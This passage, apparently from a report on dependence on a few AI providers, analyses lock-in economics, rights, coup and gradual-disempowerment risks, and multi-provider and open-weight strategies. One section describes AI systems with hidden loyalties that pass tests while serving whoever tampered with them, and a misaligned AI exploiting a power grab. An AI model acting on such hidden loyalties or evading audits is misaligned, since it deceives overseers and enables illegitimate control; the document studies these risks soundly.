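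*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer survey, gives a more hopeful impression. It catalogues 131 participatory AI projects, 39 of them led by communities. People helped define the problem in 85 of the projects and took part in governance in 72. The contrast with the earlier study comes largely from how projects were selected. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions, and searched mainly in English and German, so the catalogue can't show how common such projects are.

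Both studies found that outsiders rarely influence how the model is built. In Mushkani's catalogue, people took part in model development in nine projects and in training in 16. When a hospital rents a closed model, the provider does that work long before any patient hears of the tool. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes WeBuildAI, a project that had more control over its own system. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations together designed its algorithm for allocating donations, whereas the hospital's panel could only comment on a finished model. In tests on historical data, the algorithm distributed donations more equitably than people had.

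### Why a locked-in customer may stop checking

A customer's own checks on its AI can weaken much as public consultation does. If the hospital can't do anything about the faults it finds, it has less reason to pay someone to look for them. Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this idea mathematically in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. They call the result proxy compliance, in which the vendor meets every visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

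The vendor first chooses how open its product will be to inspection and how much to spend on making it safer. The customer sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the product, and then chooses how closely to monitor it. Harm may then occur. The regulator follows fixed rules and can penalise the vendor only if somebody has produced usable evidence.

The vendor makes its product just open enough to pass the purchasing rules of its customer, a hospital. More openness would cost money and help the regulator find grounds for a penalty. The hospital monitors the product because evidence lets it recover part of its losses, but only if it can credibly demand compensation or threaten to leave. Switching costs make those threats weaker, so the hospital monitors less, and the vendor faces fewer penalties and spends less on safety.

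In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. The vendor can lower it by an amount e. The hospital's monitoring effort is m, and s is the switching cost in abstract units. With most other quantities set to 1, the two sides' choices settle where

m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + s)

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m)

The term exp(−0.2 − m) is the chance that no usable evidence emerges, where 0.2 is the openness that the purchasing rules require. In the first equation, the hospital monitors until further monitoring would cost more than it returns. In the second, the vendor improves safety until further improvement would cost more than the penalties it avoids.

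Suppose s is 9, so the hospital can recover only a tenth of its loss even when it has evidence. It then hardly monitors (m = 0.03), and the vendor lowers the chance of harm by 23 percentage points, to 37%. If portability rules reduce s to 1, the hospital can recover half its loss and monitors more than three times as much. The vendor then lowers the chance of harm by 33 points, to 27%. The product is equally open to inspection in both cases, so an official who examined only the vendor's paperwork would see no difference.

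The table also shows the two extremes, which follow from the same equations, and a case in which Burnat and Davidson combine easier switching with a strong independent audit.

| Situation | Monitoring | Reduction in harm by the vendor | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching impossible | 0 | 0.18 | 42% |
| High switching cost (s = 9) | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching cost (s = 1) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
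| No switching cost | 0.15 | 0.39 | 21% |
| Low switching cost and independent audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Going from impossible to free switching halves the chance of harm. The remaining 21% isn't due to lock-in, but to evidence still being scarce and the hospital still having to pay to look for it. An independent audit reduces harm more than free switching does in this example because it exposes the vendor to penalties whether or not the customer is watching. Burnat and Davidson show that a strong enough audit works at any level of lock-in, and that mandatory incident reports and liability for actual harm also help. But they warn that an audit the vendor has captured would add little. The perfect score in the last row also depends heavily on the model's simple formula, in which enough spending removes all risk.

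Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from real contracts. Their model has one vendor and one round of play. Over several rounds, a careless vendor might lose its reputation, although it might also learn how little effort satisfies its customers. Rival vendors could offer to pay for a customer's move. The model also treats the switching cost as fixed, but a real vendor can raise it, for example by using formats that no other product reads.

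More seriously, the model treats monitoring only as a way to produce evidence against the vendor and omits that it can protect patients directly. A hospital that discovers the chest-pain fault can tell its staff that afternoon to move women with chest pain up the queue, regardless of the tool's output. This gives a locked-in hospital a reason to monitor more closely than one that could leave, because its own monitoring may be the only protection available. The model's prediction therefore fits best where staff can't easily override the tool because they are too few or have lost the skill. Nobody has tested the prediction yet. Burnat and Davidson suggest studying customers before and after they change providers to see whether those who can leave more easily check more.

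### Which rights are at stake?

Patients appear in that model only as people who might suffer harm, but they also have legal rights. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, reviewed how concentrated control of AI could affect the rights in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It does not give a patient a direct claim against an AI company for every business decision, though laws on data protection, employment and AI regulate much of what companies do.

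Marciniak sees the greatest risk where people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. Size is not one of these conditions, so a huge provider that explains its decisions and answers to a court may threaten rights less than a small one that does neither.

An employee whose firm uses a rented AI system to help decide promotions may suspect that it scores women lower and ask for an explanation. Her employer has her score but doesn't know how the system produced it. The software vendor knows the settings, and the model's developer knows how the model works, but she has no contract with either. Her employer could demand the information if it could switch providers. If it can't, she may be unable to prove discrimination, and her rights to equal treatment and an effective remedy would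 do little to protect her in practice. The Charter also protects workers' rights to information, consultation and fair conditions, but her union would lack the same information when trying to enforce them.

Dependence affects other rights in different ways. Workplace software can threaten privacy by combining a person's location, keystrokes and voice into a profile that no single record would reveal. Scientific freedom suffers if university researchers need computing power from the companies whose claims they want to check. A state that keeps formal authority over the AI in its hospitals but lacks the expertise to verify what that AI does can't reliably protect patients' health or their right to a remedy.

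Marciniak describes these as risks and does not claim to have found violations. The article is a narrative review, so it doesn't measure how often they happen. Some of its most concrete evidence concerns data centres that compete with their neighbours for electricity in Ireland and for water in Chile. Those disputes show large companies imposing burdens on people who have little say, but they have more to do with where companies build than with customers who cannot leave. The argument about remedies is the most relevant to lock-in, but it rests more on reasoning than on documented cases.

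The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using certain high-risk systems. On Winner's account, they have the most freedom to refuse at that point. Marciniak wants them to repeat the assessment whenever the model or provider changes, which would help to catch harms that nobody foresaw. But if a locked-in hospital's second assessment revealed the chest-pain fault, the hospital, like its patients' panel, would have good information and no quick way to use it.

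### People who cannot leave but can vote or sue

Hardly anyone can choose their police force or planning authority, and most households can't switch water companies. Yet people change these services through elections, public hearings and lawsuits. Participation therefore doesn't require the possibility of exit, which might seem to weaken the argument so far.

In one of Arnstein's cases, Philadelphia residents could not opt out of the city's plans for their neighbourhood, but they won a share of control by threatening to organise a protest against the city's application for federal money. The city wanted their endorsement, so it accepted their rewritten rules on participation word for word. In Emerson's terms, the residents had power because the city depended on them.

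Elections are less reliable for people who are few or easily overlooked. Arnstein recounts a dispute about whether elected councils already represent poor neighbourhoods. Daniel Moynihan thought they did, but Adam Walinsky pointed to Bedford-Stuyvesant, a district of New York with 450,000 people, as many as Cincinnati. Although its residents could vote, the district had gone years without any federal money for urban renewal, and it got its first member of Congress in 1968 only after a lawsuit.

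So participation can work without exit if it produces a decision that somebody can enforce, such as a vote or court order. Lock-in makes enforcement harder when the decision binds the customer but the supplier controls what has to change. A judge could order the hospital to stop using a tool that discriminates against women. If the hospital had no substitute, the judge would have to consider what would happen in the emergency department that evening, and might reasonably give the hospital a year to comply, during which it could keep using the tool.

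A legislature can avoid some of this by binding the provider directly. If a law required every triage model sold in the country to pass a test on women with chest pain, the provider would have to fix its model or give up the national market, and no hospital would need to switch providers. This would probably work in a large country, because the provider would want to keep selling there. The provider might withdraw from a small country instead, and if the hospitals there had no alternative, the legislature would face the same choice as the hospital's board.

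Workers have sometimes gained control over AI without changing the model. Marciniak cites the 2023 agreement between the Writers Guild of America and the Hollywood studios, which prevents studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay and from requiring writers to use AI. The union won these terms after a long strike, which hurt the studios because they still needed writers. The hospital's triage nurses could have bargained for a rule that a nurse must review every ranking, and they would then have identified many of the women whom the tool underrated. But they would have had to bargain while the hospital still depended on them.

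## Could dependence on a few AI providers lead to a catastrophic concentration of power?

The Hollywood writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed them. Ordinary people have similar leverage because governments and armies need them to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could take this leverage away from almost everyone. A small group that controlled the AI might then rule without anyone else's cooperation. Or institutions might gradually stop serving people they no longer needed, without anyone planning it.

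Power is already very unequal, so the word "catastrophic" needs a threshold. The essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist, which is close to Emerson's definition. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, focuses on a world where a handful of people can make all the important decisions about the future. According to that article, no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. A provider that overcharged every hospital in Europe would do serious harm but still be far below this threshold.

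### A small group that no longer needs accomplices

A coup normally takes many people. Soldiers have to seize buildings, officials have to follow the new rulers' instructions, and others have to stand aside. Any of them can refuse or warn somebody. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could do the accomplices' work and identify three risk factors.

One danger is AI that is loyal to a leader instead of to the law. A president might have military systems built to follow his personal instructions. A human officer can refuse an order to arrest members of parliament, but a system built this way would carry it out. The danger therefore includes elected leaders who want to stay in office, as well as outsiders who want to take power.

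An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, behaving normally in tests and daily use while secretly working for whoever tampered with its training, such as a company executive or a foreign intelligence service. If developers used that system to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that small models with a planted loyalty mostly passed tests that relied on questioning the model, whereas checks of the training data could reveal the tampering. A customer that rents a closed model can question it but can't see its training data, so the customer has to trust the provider or an inspector whom the provider lets in.

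The remaining factor is exclusive access. Companies already use some models they have not released. If one company's unreleased model were far ahead of all others, its leaders could set huge numbers of copies to work on hacking, strategy or weapons design, and nobody else would have comparable AI to detect or resist them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A group with enough capable AI could attempt something on that scale without persuading that many people to take part.

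Nobody has carried out a coup like this, and armies have strong reasons to test and restrict any autonomous weapon. 80,000 Hours concedes in its profile that mature democracies almost never suffer coups, but notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough elsewhere, when the plotters persuaded other forces not to intervene. Rose Hadshar wrote that profile and co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the agreement between the two is not independent support.

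The plotters would also risk losing control of the AI, because getting rid of people who might refuse orders also gets rid of people who could restrain it. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor argued that a human attempt to seize power with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, to take power itself. Fear of this might deter some plotters, though probably not the most reckless.

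### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower route that doesn't require anyone to plot. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also can't function without human work, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the second reason because no society has ever been without it.

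Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Rulers of rentier states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and often give less attention to everyone else. Norway is an exception because it remained a democracy after it found oil, but it was already a democracy with strong institutions and still needed its people to work.

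Competition speeds up this process. A company that has a person review every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a government that holds back may fear falling behind other countries. Each step can be sensible on its own. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now rely on the state for that income, and the state depends less on them.

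Life might improve for a long time under these conditions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are well off but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. They think the process could end in human extinction.

The slow route might leave no human in charge, not even the owners of the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. "Concentration of power" therefore describes the sudden route better than the slow one, where the main danger is that people in general lose control.

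### What dependence on providers adds

A government could use models it built itself for a coup, and companies could replace workers with models they own. But when many institutions rent AI from the same few providers, both routes to concentrated power become easier in three ways.

| What dependence adds | In a sudden seizure of power | In a slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| One supply reaches many institutions | Tampering with one model could affect ministries, banks and police forces at once | Many institutions automate the same work together, so few keep an older method to return to |
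| Staff who could refuse orders have gone | Fewer officials can notice an unlawful instruction or decline to carry it out | Workers lose the threat of a strike, and the institution loses people who would object |
| There is no working substitute | An institution that discovers the misuse may have to leave the system running | Voters and courts can demand a change that nobody can make quickly |

The lack of a substitute is especially dangerous in a coup because a coup can be over within days. The customer in the earlier example needed 60 days to change models. An army that discovered a hidden loyalty in its AI would have to switch the system off immediately, which would be safe only if the army could still communicate and fight without it.

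### From a service contract to lasting control

For an ordinary service contract to end in lasting control by a small group, at least seven things would have to be true.

1. Many important institutions rely on the same few providers. This is partly observed. The OneGov deals gave millions of US government users access to tools from the same few providers, and Anthropic's own figures show rapid growth in use of Claude. Neither fact shows how many decisions the tools make. The premise would fail if institutions used AI only for minor tasks, or divided critical work among suppliers that had little in common.

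2. These institutions lose the people who could do the work themselves or refuse an order. Machines have displaced skilled workers in particular industries, as in McCormick's factory, but for a whole government or army this is conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, so the loss could begin before the AI is good enough. A legal duty to keep trained staff would help prevent it.

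3. The institutions can't replace the supply in time. The evidence for this is better, since the Pentagon's contractors were slow to remove Claude and British ministers decided they could not quickly remove Palantir. On the other hand, the US health department managed without Claude for general office work. A fallback that staff had rehearsed would break this link.

4. A small group commands the supply and escapes effective checks. The command itself is observed. One letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models, and a provider's executives can retire a model when they choose. Escaping checks altogether is conjecture, and hidden loyalties are publicly known only from experiments. Independent inspection of training, or a rule that several people must approve any change to a model, would make this harder.

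5. Command of the supply becomes command of the institution. If a provider switches off the hospital's triage tool, it hurts the hospital but doesn't make the staff obey. To direct an institution, the group needs people who give in to threats or AI that acts on its instructions. Threats have a mixed record. Anthropic made security commitments to get its models back on sale, but it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons. Control through the AI itself would require the institution to let the AI act without review, and it would fail if staff checked important actions.

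6. Control of several institutions adds up to control of the state. This is conjecture. Enough of the army and police would have to be automated, or willing to stand aside, for the group to defeat those who resisted. It would fail if human soldiers defended the constitution, or if different commanders controlled AI systems that did not share a supplier.

7. The group keeps its power. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would no longer work against rulers whose economy and army ran on AI, and that AI could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. This too is conjecture. The group might quarrel, a rival state might intervene, or the AI might stop obeying.

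The slow route needs the first three premises but no conspiracy. Competition has to keep pushing institutions to rely less on people, and attempts to reverse this have to fail. The competitive pressure is familiar, since firms have always competed to cut labour costs, but the claim that attempts at reversal would fail is a forecast about how voters, workers and governments would respond.

A chain of seven premises is much less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 70% chance of being true once the earlier ones were. The whole chain would then have about an 8% chance. If the first three were certain, that would rise to 24%, and if all seven were at 90%, it would be 48%. The answer therefore depends heavily on the later premises, which have the least evidence. The chain also covers only one path, and a president who already controlled the army could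 skip much of it.

Published estimates don't resolve this question. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement in 2024 was that there was a 50% chance humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy at more than 50%. It includes a simulation in which the time for effective intervention runs out around 2027, but the simulation depends on assumptions about how fast AI displaces workers, and the post's author expects to be wrong in specific ways. Neither estimate isolates the effect of dependence on a few providers.

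### Would rivals, governments or courts prevent it?

No AI company is close to commanding a country today. The technical lead changes hands every few weeks, and a customer that distrusts one provider can at least start moving to another. 80,000 Hours argues that the leader could gain a permanent advantage if AI took over AI research, because each improved model would speed up work on the next. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments, but estimates of how much this helps come mainly from the companies themselves. The frequent changes in the lead suggest that it has not yet given anyone a lasting advantage, and 80,000 Hours accepts that the effect may turn out to be weak. Competition offers less protection on the slow route, because it is one of the reasons institutions stop employing people.

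Governments also have police, soldiers and the legal power to close a data centre. Anthropic obeyed the export order despite disagreeing with it, which is good evidence that a company would struggle to seize power from a strong state. But the state's strength addresses only one of the threats in *AI-Enabled Coups*. It is less reassuring when the threat comes from the state's own leaders, who could command both the providers and the army. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might prevent a takeover by executives but make one by officials easier.

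Courts can restrain officials as well as companies. Judge Lin blocked several of the government's measures against Anthropic within a month. But in an interview presented by Qureshi, Hadshar doubted that checks and balances that evolved "to work at human speeds" would carry over to AI. The export order lasted less than three weeks, which is less time than Lin took to issue her first ruling. Judges also need somebody to enforce their decisions, and AI built to be loyal to the president would not obey a court instead, as a marshal or a civil servant can choose to do.

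Adoption may be slower than these arguments assume. Institutions have to test systems, train staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, and those that distrust AI may keep it out of weapons and courts. Forecasts of full automation are also very uncertain. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. The survey predates today's models, and the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question strongly affected the answers.

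Slow adoption makes the sudden route less likely because human soldiers and officials stay in place for longer. It also gives societies more time to notice the slow route, but doesn't by itself change the outcome of that route. Kulveit and colleagues argue that many small steps could have the same result as a sudden leap in AI's abilities if competition keeps pushing in the same direction.

### Could the people who depend on AI organise?

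Almost everyone would lose if a few people took control, including most of those who are powerful now. 80,000 Hours considers this shared interest a reason for hope. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out organised resistance almost entirely. In its scenarios, he says, each change reinforces the next, while the people affected mostly look on. History suggests that they would fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

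Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control of how companies deploy AI. The worldwide, permanent loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would have to happen despite all these differences.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that people would notice and coordinate. They reply that companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and changing public opinion, and that governments could use AI to predict and stop unrest. Countries that held back might also become poorer and weaker than those that didn't. Jedlička fairly criticizes them for discussing open conflict too briefly. But his examples are only partly encouraging, because he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.

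He also describes how dependence could divide the resistance. People whose jobs and businesses rely on AI could become what he calls "AI-loyalists", who join the companies in defending the system against those it has harmed. They need not admire the provider. If a protest movement demanded that the government shut down a model, the hospital's managers might oppose the shutdown because patients were waiting. Many institutions best placed to challenge a provider would have similar reasons not to.

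Timing also affects whether dependants can organise successfully. A strike works while the employer still needs the workers. Similarly, hospitals that form a coalition, the last of Emerson's four balancing operations, can bargain hard with a provider that depends on fees from customers like them. They would have much less influence over a provider that earned most of its income by running businesses with its own AI.

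## Do several providers, or a model of one's own, restore independence?

A hospital can reduce its dependence on an AI provider without waiting for other hospitals to form a coalition. It can keep a rival provider's model ready to use, or run a model on its own machines. Both are ways of cultivating other sources, the second of Emerson's balancing operations. Either would weaken the provider's power over the hospital, but by less if the old and new sources depend on the same suppliers. Two providers' models may run in the same company's data centres, and a model on the hospital's own machines still needs chips from another company.

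### Building a service on two providers

To be able to change the provider behind its three tools quickly, the hospital would rebuild the service in five steps.

1. It puts a router between the tools and the models. The router is a program that keeps a list of approved models and translates each request into the format that the chosen provider expects. If the first provider returns an error or takes too long, the router tries the second. Because vendors supply the tools, the hospital's contracts must oblige them to send requests through its router.
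2. It keeps its own records and tests. Prompts, documents, requests and answers stay on the hospital's systems, along with several hundred past cases on whose correct ranking its doctors have agreed. Engineers run both models on those cases whenever a model or prompt changes.
3. It gives the second model daily work. A backup that nobody uses can fail unnoticed, perhaps because the provider has retired that version or lowered the account's usage limit. The second model could write half of the record summaries. In triage, alternating between models might rank similar patients differently, so the second model ranks every arrival in the background and staff see only the first model's ranking.
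4. It prepares a reduced service that needs neither model. Nurses rank patients with a printed protocol, and staff look up drug rules in the original documents.
5. It rehearses. Once a quarter, engineers block the first provider for a day and time the change. Once a year, they block both.

Each step replaces one dependence with another that should be easier to bear.

| Part | Dependence it removes | Dependence it creates |
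|---|---|---|
| Router | Tools tied to one provider's format | All requests pass through the router and whoever runs it |
| Own records and tests | The provider's account as the only home of the hospital's work | Staff who keep the tests up to date and the records secure |
| Second model in use | One provider's permission | A second contract, and a second company that receives patient data |
| Reduced service | Both providers | Enough nurses who still know how to rank patients |
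| Rehearsals | Trust in an untested plan | Managers willing to disrupt normal work |

The router can become a new point of control. If the hospital rents one from a company such as Vercel, that company can see every request and cut off both models at once. If the hospital runs its own, a fault in it stops all three tools. The hospital can limit the damage by running two copies of the router and giving each tool a direct connection to one provider for emergencies.

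A router also doesn't make it easier to move the other services an application uses. Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, argues that cloud companies bundle models with storage, databases and management tools, so a customer who wants a cheaper model may have to replace half a dozen services first. He has a commercial interest in this argument because Tailscale's product works across providers, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence that most of the cost of moving lies outside the model.

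Preparation costs money every year, while a sudden withdrawal may never happen. The customer in the earlier example would lose $3 million during a 60-day migration, but only $50,000 if rehearsals let it switch in one day. If the second model, the tests and the rehearsals cost $150,000 a year, they pay for themselves when the chance of a sudden withdrawal is above about 5% a year. This estimate leaves out ordinary outages, the better terms that a customer able to leave can demand, and any harm to patients, all of which strengthen the case for preparing. For an office that uses AI to tidy up its emails, the reduced service alone would probably be enough.

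### When both providers fail together

Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable for 1% of 1% of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

That is 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that 10% of each provider's failures come from something that stops both of them. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The shared cause stops both providers 0.1% of the time. Each also fails on its own 0.9% of the time, and these separate failures occasionally coincide:

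0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 0.11%

The hospital now has neither model for nine and a half hours a year, about eleven times as long as before. The shared cause accounts for more than 90% of that time.

Adding a third provider with the same weakness would reduce the nine and a half hours of annual downtime by only about 42 minutes, because all three would still fail together 0.1% of the time. Choosing two providers with half as many shared failures would save more than four hours. If the router breaks down 0.1% of the time, it adds almost nine hours a year, nearly doubling the total.

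The 10% is only an illustration. To estimate the true figure, the hospital would have to find out what its providers share, starting with the cloud. Microsoft sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud. If a hospital buys both there, Microsoft could end its access to both by closing a single account. Buying one of the models directly from its developer would remove that weakness, provided the developer didn't run it in Microsoft's data centres.

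Chips are another shared dependency, although a manufacturer can't ordinarily switch off chips it has already sold. A fault in the software that drives them could affect several clouds at once, and a shortage would limit how fast any provider could take on new customers. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that France's competition authority was concerned about the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and that US officials suspected Nvidia of making it harder for buyers to switch suppliers. Google's own chips offer some diversity.

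When a large provider goes down, customers with routers all send their work to the same few rivals, and the combined demand may exceed the rivals' capacity. A hospital that pays its second provider to reserve capacity is safer than one that assumes capacity will be available.

Outage statistics don't predict deliberate refusals. When several providers refuse the same customer, the cause is usually a law that binds them all. The export order of June 2026 named only two Anthropic models, so a second American provider would have kept the hospital's tools running. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor bound every American company, so adding a second American provider gives no protection against sanctions of that kind. The Pentagon's new AI suppliers protect it from Anthropic's refusal, but they would give a foreign ministry of defence little protection from the US government.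 Keeping the servers at home doesn't guarantee independence either because, as Pennarun points out, knowing where computers are doesn't tell you who controls them.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A router can detect when a provider has stopped answering, but not when a model has given a confident wrong answer. The hospital's second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if the two make mistakes on different patients.

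Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with three datasets. The first contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. The second contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand for comparison. On the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that accurate models would not seem alike merely because both got most answers right.

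Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of models actually picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

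One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A customer therefore can't tell from the providers' names whether it has bought two different models.

Some of this agreement can arise without a shared flaw. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and when the official answer is mistaken, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Comparing their agreement with random choice therefore overstates how much of it comes from shared flaws. The explanation hardly matters to the hospital, though, because if both models make the same plausible mistake, asking the second gives false reassurance.

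*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in predictions. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. Averaging two forecasts with independent errors of similar size would halve the mean squared error. At a correlation of 0.77, the reduction is only about 11%. The study puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from earlier research, and an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, the result suggests that three leading models are a poor substitute for three independent opinions.

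Similar models can also limit the choices of people who aren't customers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. All the firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants were presumably unqualified and human recruiters would have rejected them too. But the simulation shows how a qualified person whom one model underrates could get the same judgement everywhere, even when firms use a variety of providers.

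If the first model gives women with chest pain too low a priority, the hospital shouldn't count on the second to rank them correctly. To check whether it does, the hospital needs cases whose priority doctors have agreed on, with enough women among them.

### Running an open-weight model

The hospital could download an open-weight model instead of renting a second closed one. The developer couldn't then switch off the hospital's copy, retire it or change its behaviour, and wouldn't see the hospital's requests. The hospital's tests would stay valid until the hospital itself changed something. The same permanence worries people who fear misuse, because a developer can't take a model back from criminals either.

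A computer running a model holds the model's parameters in fast memory and works through them for each token of the answer. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in the usual 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, can cut this to 35 gigabytes at 4 bits each, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. The strongest open-weight models are much larger. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus at 397 billion parameters, and a model that size would need about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits, which usually requires a server with several specialised chips. The hospital also needs software to run the model, staff to secure and repair the system, and a second machine if it can't tolerate a breakdown.

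These costs are mostly fixed, so self-hosting is expensive for a customer with little work to do. Suppose the servers and staff cost the hospital $300,000 a year, and an outside company would run the same model for $1 per million tokens. If the hospital summarises 2,000 records a day at 10,000 tokens each, it uses 7.3 billion tokens a year, for which the outside company would charge $7,300. Its own system costs about 40 times as much, and would break even only at about 300 billion tokens a year. These prices are invented, but the conclusion holds for a fairly wide range of prices. A single hospital would run its own model for privacy or security of supply, and could save money only by sharing the system with many others.

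Free weights don't make heavy use cheap either. Pennarun writes that Character.ai, whose users chatted with AI characters for hours a day, spent roughly $10 million a month on computing in 2025. The company stopped developing its own models, adopted open-weight ones and moved some work to cheaper suppliers, but it still went bankrupt.

A middle course is to pay one company to host an open-weight model and be ready to move to another host. The hospital then doesn't need its own servers, and switching requires far less testing because the model stays the same. The hospital should still check the new host's version, because hosts may run a model at different levels of quantisation. The host can see the requests, but it has much less power to dictate terms than the sole seller of a closed model.

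Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its capability index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart, also differ by eight points, so the gap may feel larger in use than "four months" suggests. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a visual test based on assembling IKEA furniture.

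Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests and tests with private questions, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a four-month gap would really be nearly eight months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more enthusiastic. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

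For much of the hospital's work, even an eight-month lag is tolerable, since a hospital that takes half a year to test a triage model will never be using the newest one anyway. But a six-month lag could decide whether a security team finds weaknesses before attackers do.

The lag will stay short only while developers continue to publish the weights of strong models. Meta did so for its Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an API. A customer that downloaded Llama still has it but can be denied the next version, and after a few years the old model may be a poor substitute.

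### Who makes a downloaded model run?

A model's parameters can't be used without software to run them. Much of that software is open source, so anyone may copy and alter it. One of the most widely used projects is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's first LLaMA model on ordinary computers. Popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio now rely on it.

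In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) investigated who does the work on llama.cpp. They collected all 7,681 changes the project had accepted by March 2026. They used the files each change touched to classify it as concerning a type of chip, a particular model, file conversion or something else. They identified contributors' employers from email addresses and online profiles, and read company statements, blogs and project discussions to understand why firms took part.

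Individuals without a known corporate tie made about 65% of the accepted changes to llama.cpp in its first months, but only about 30% by 2026, as the share from companies and the core team grew. Hardware makers had the clearest motive to contribute, because llama.cpp can make their chips useful for AI. By March 2026 it supported 17 kinds of hardware, including products from Apple, Intel, AMD, Huawei and Qualcomm, most of which have little presence in cloud AI. A hospital that runs its own model can therefore choose among more chip suppliers than a cloud customer usually can.

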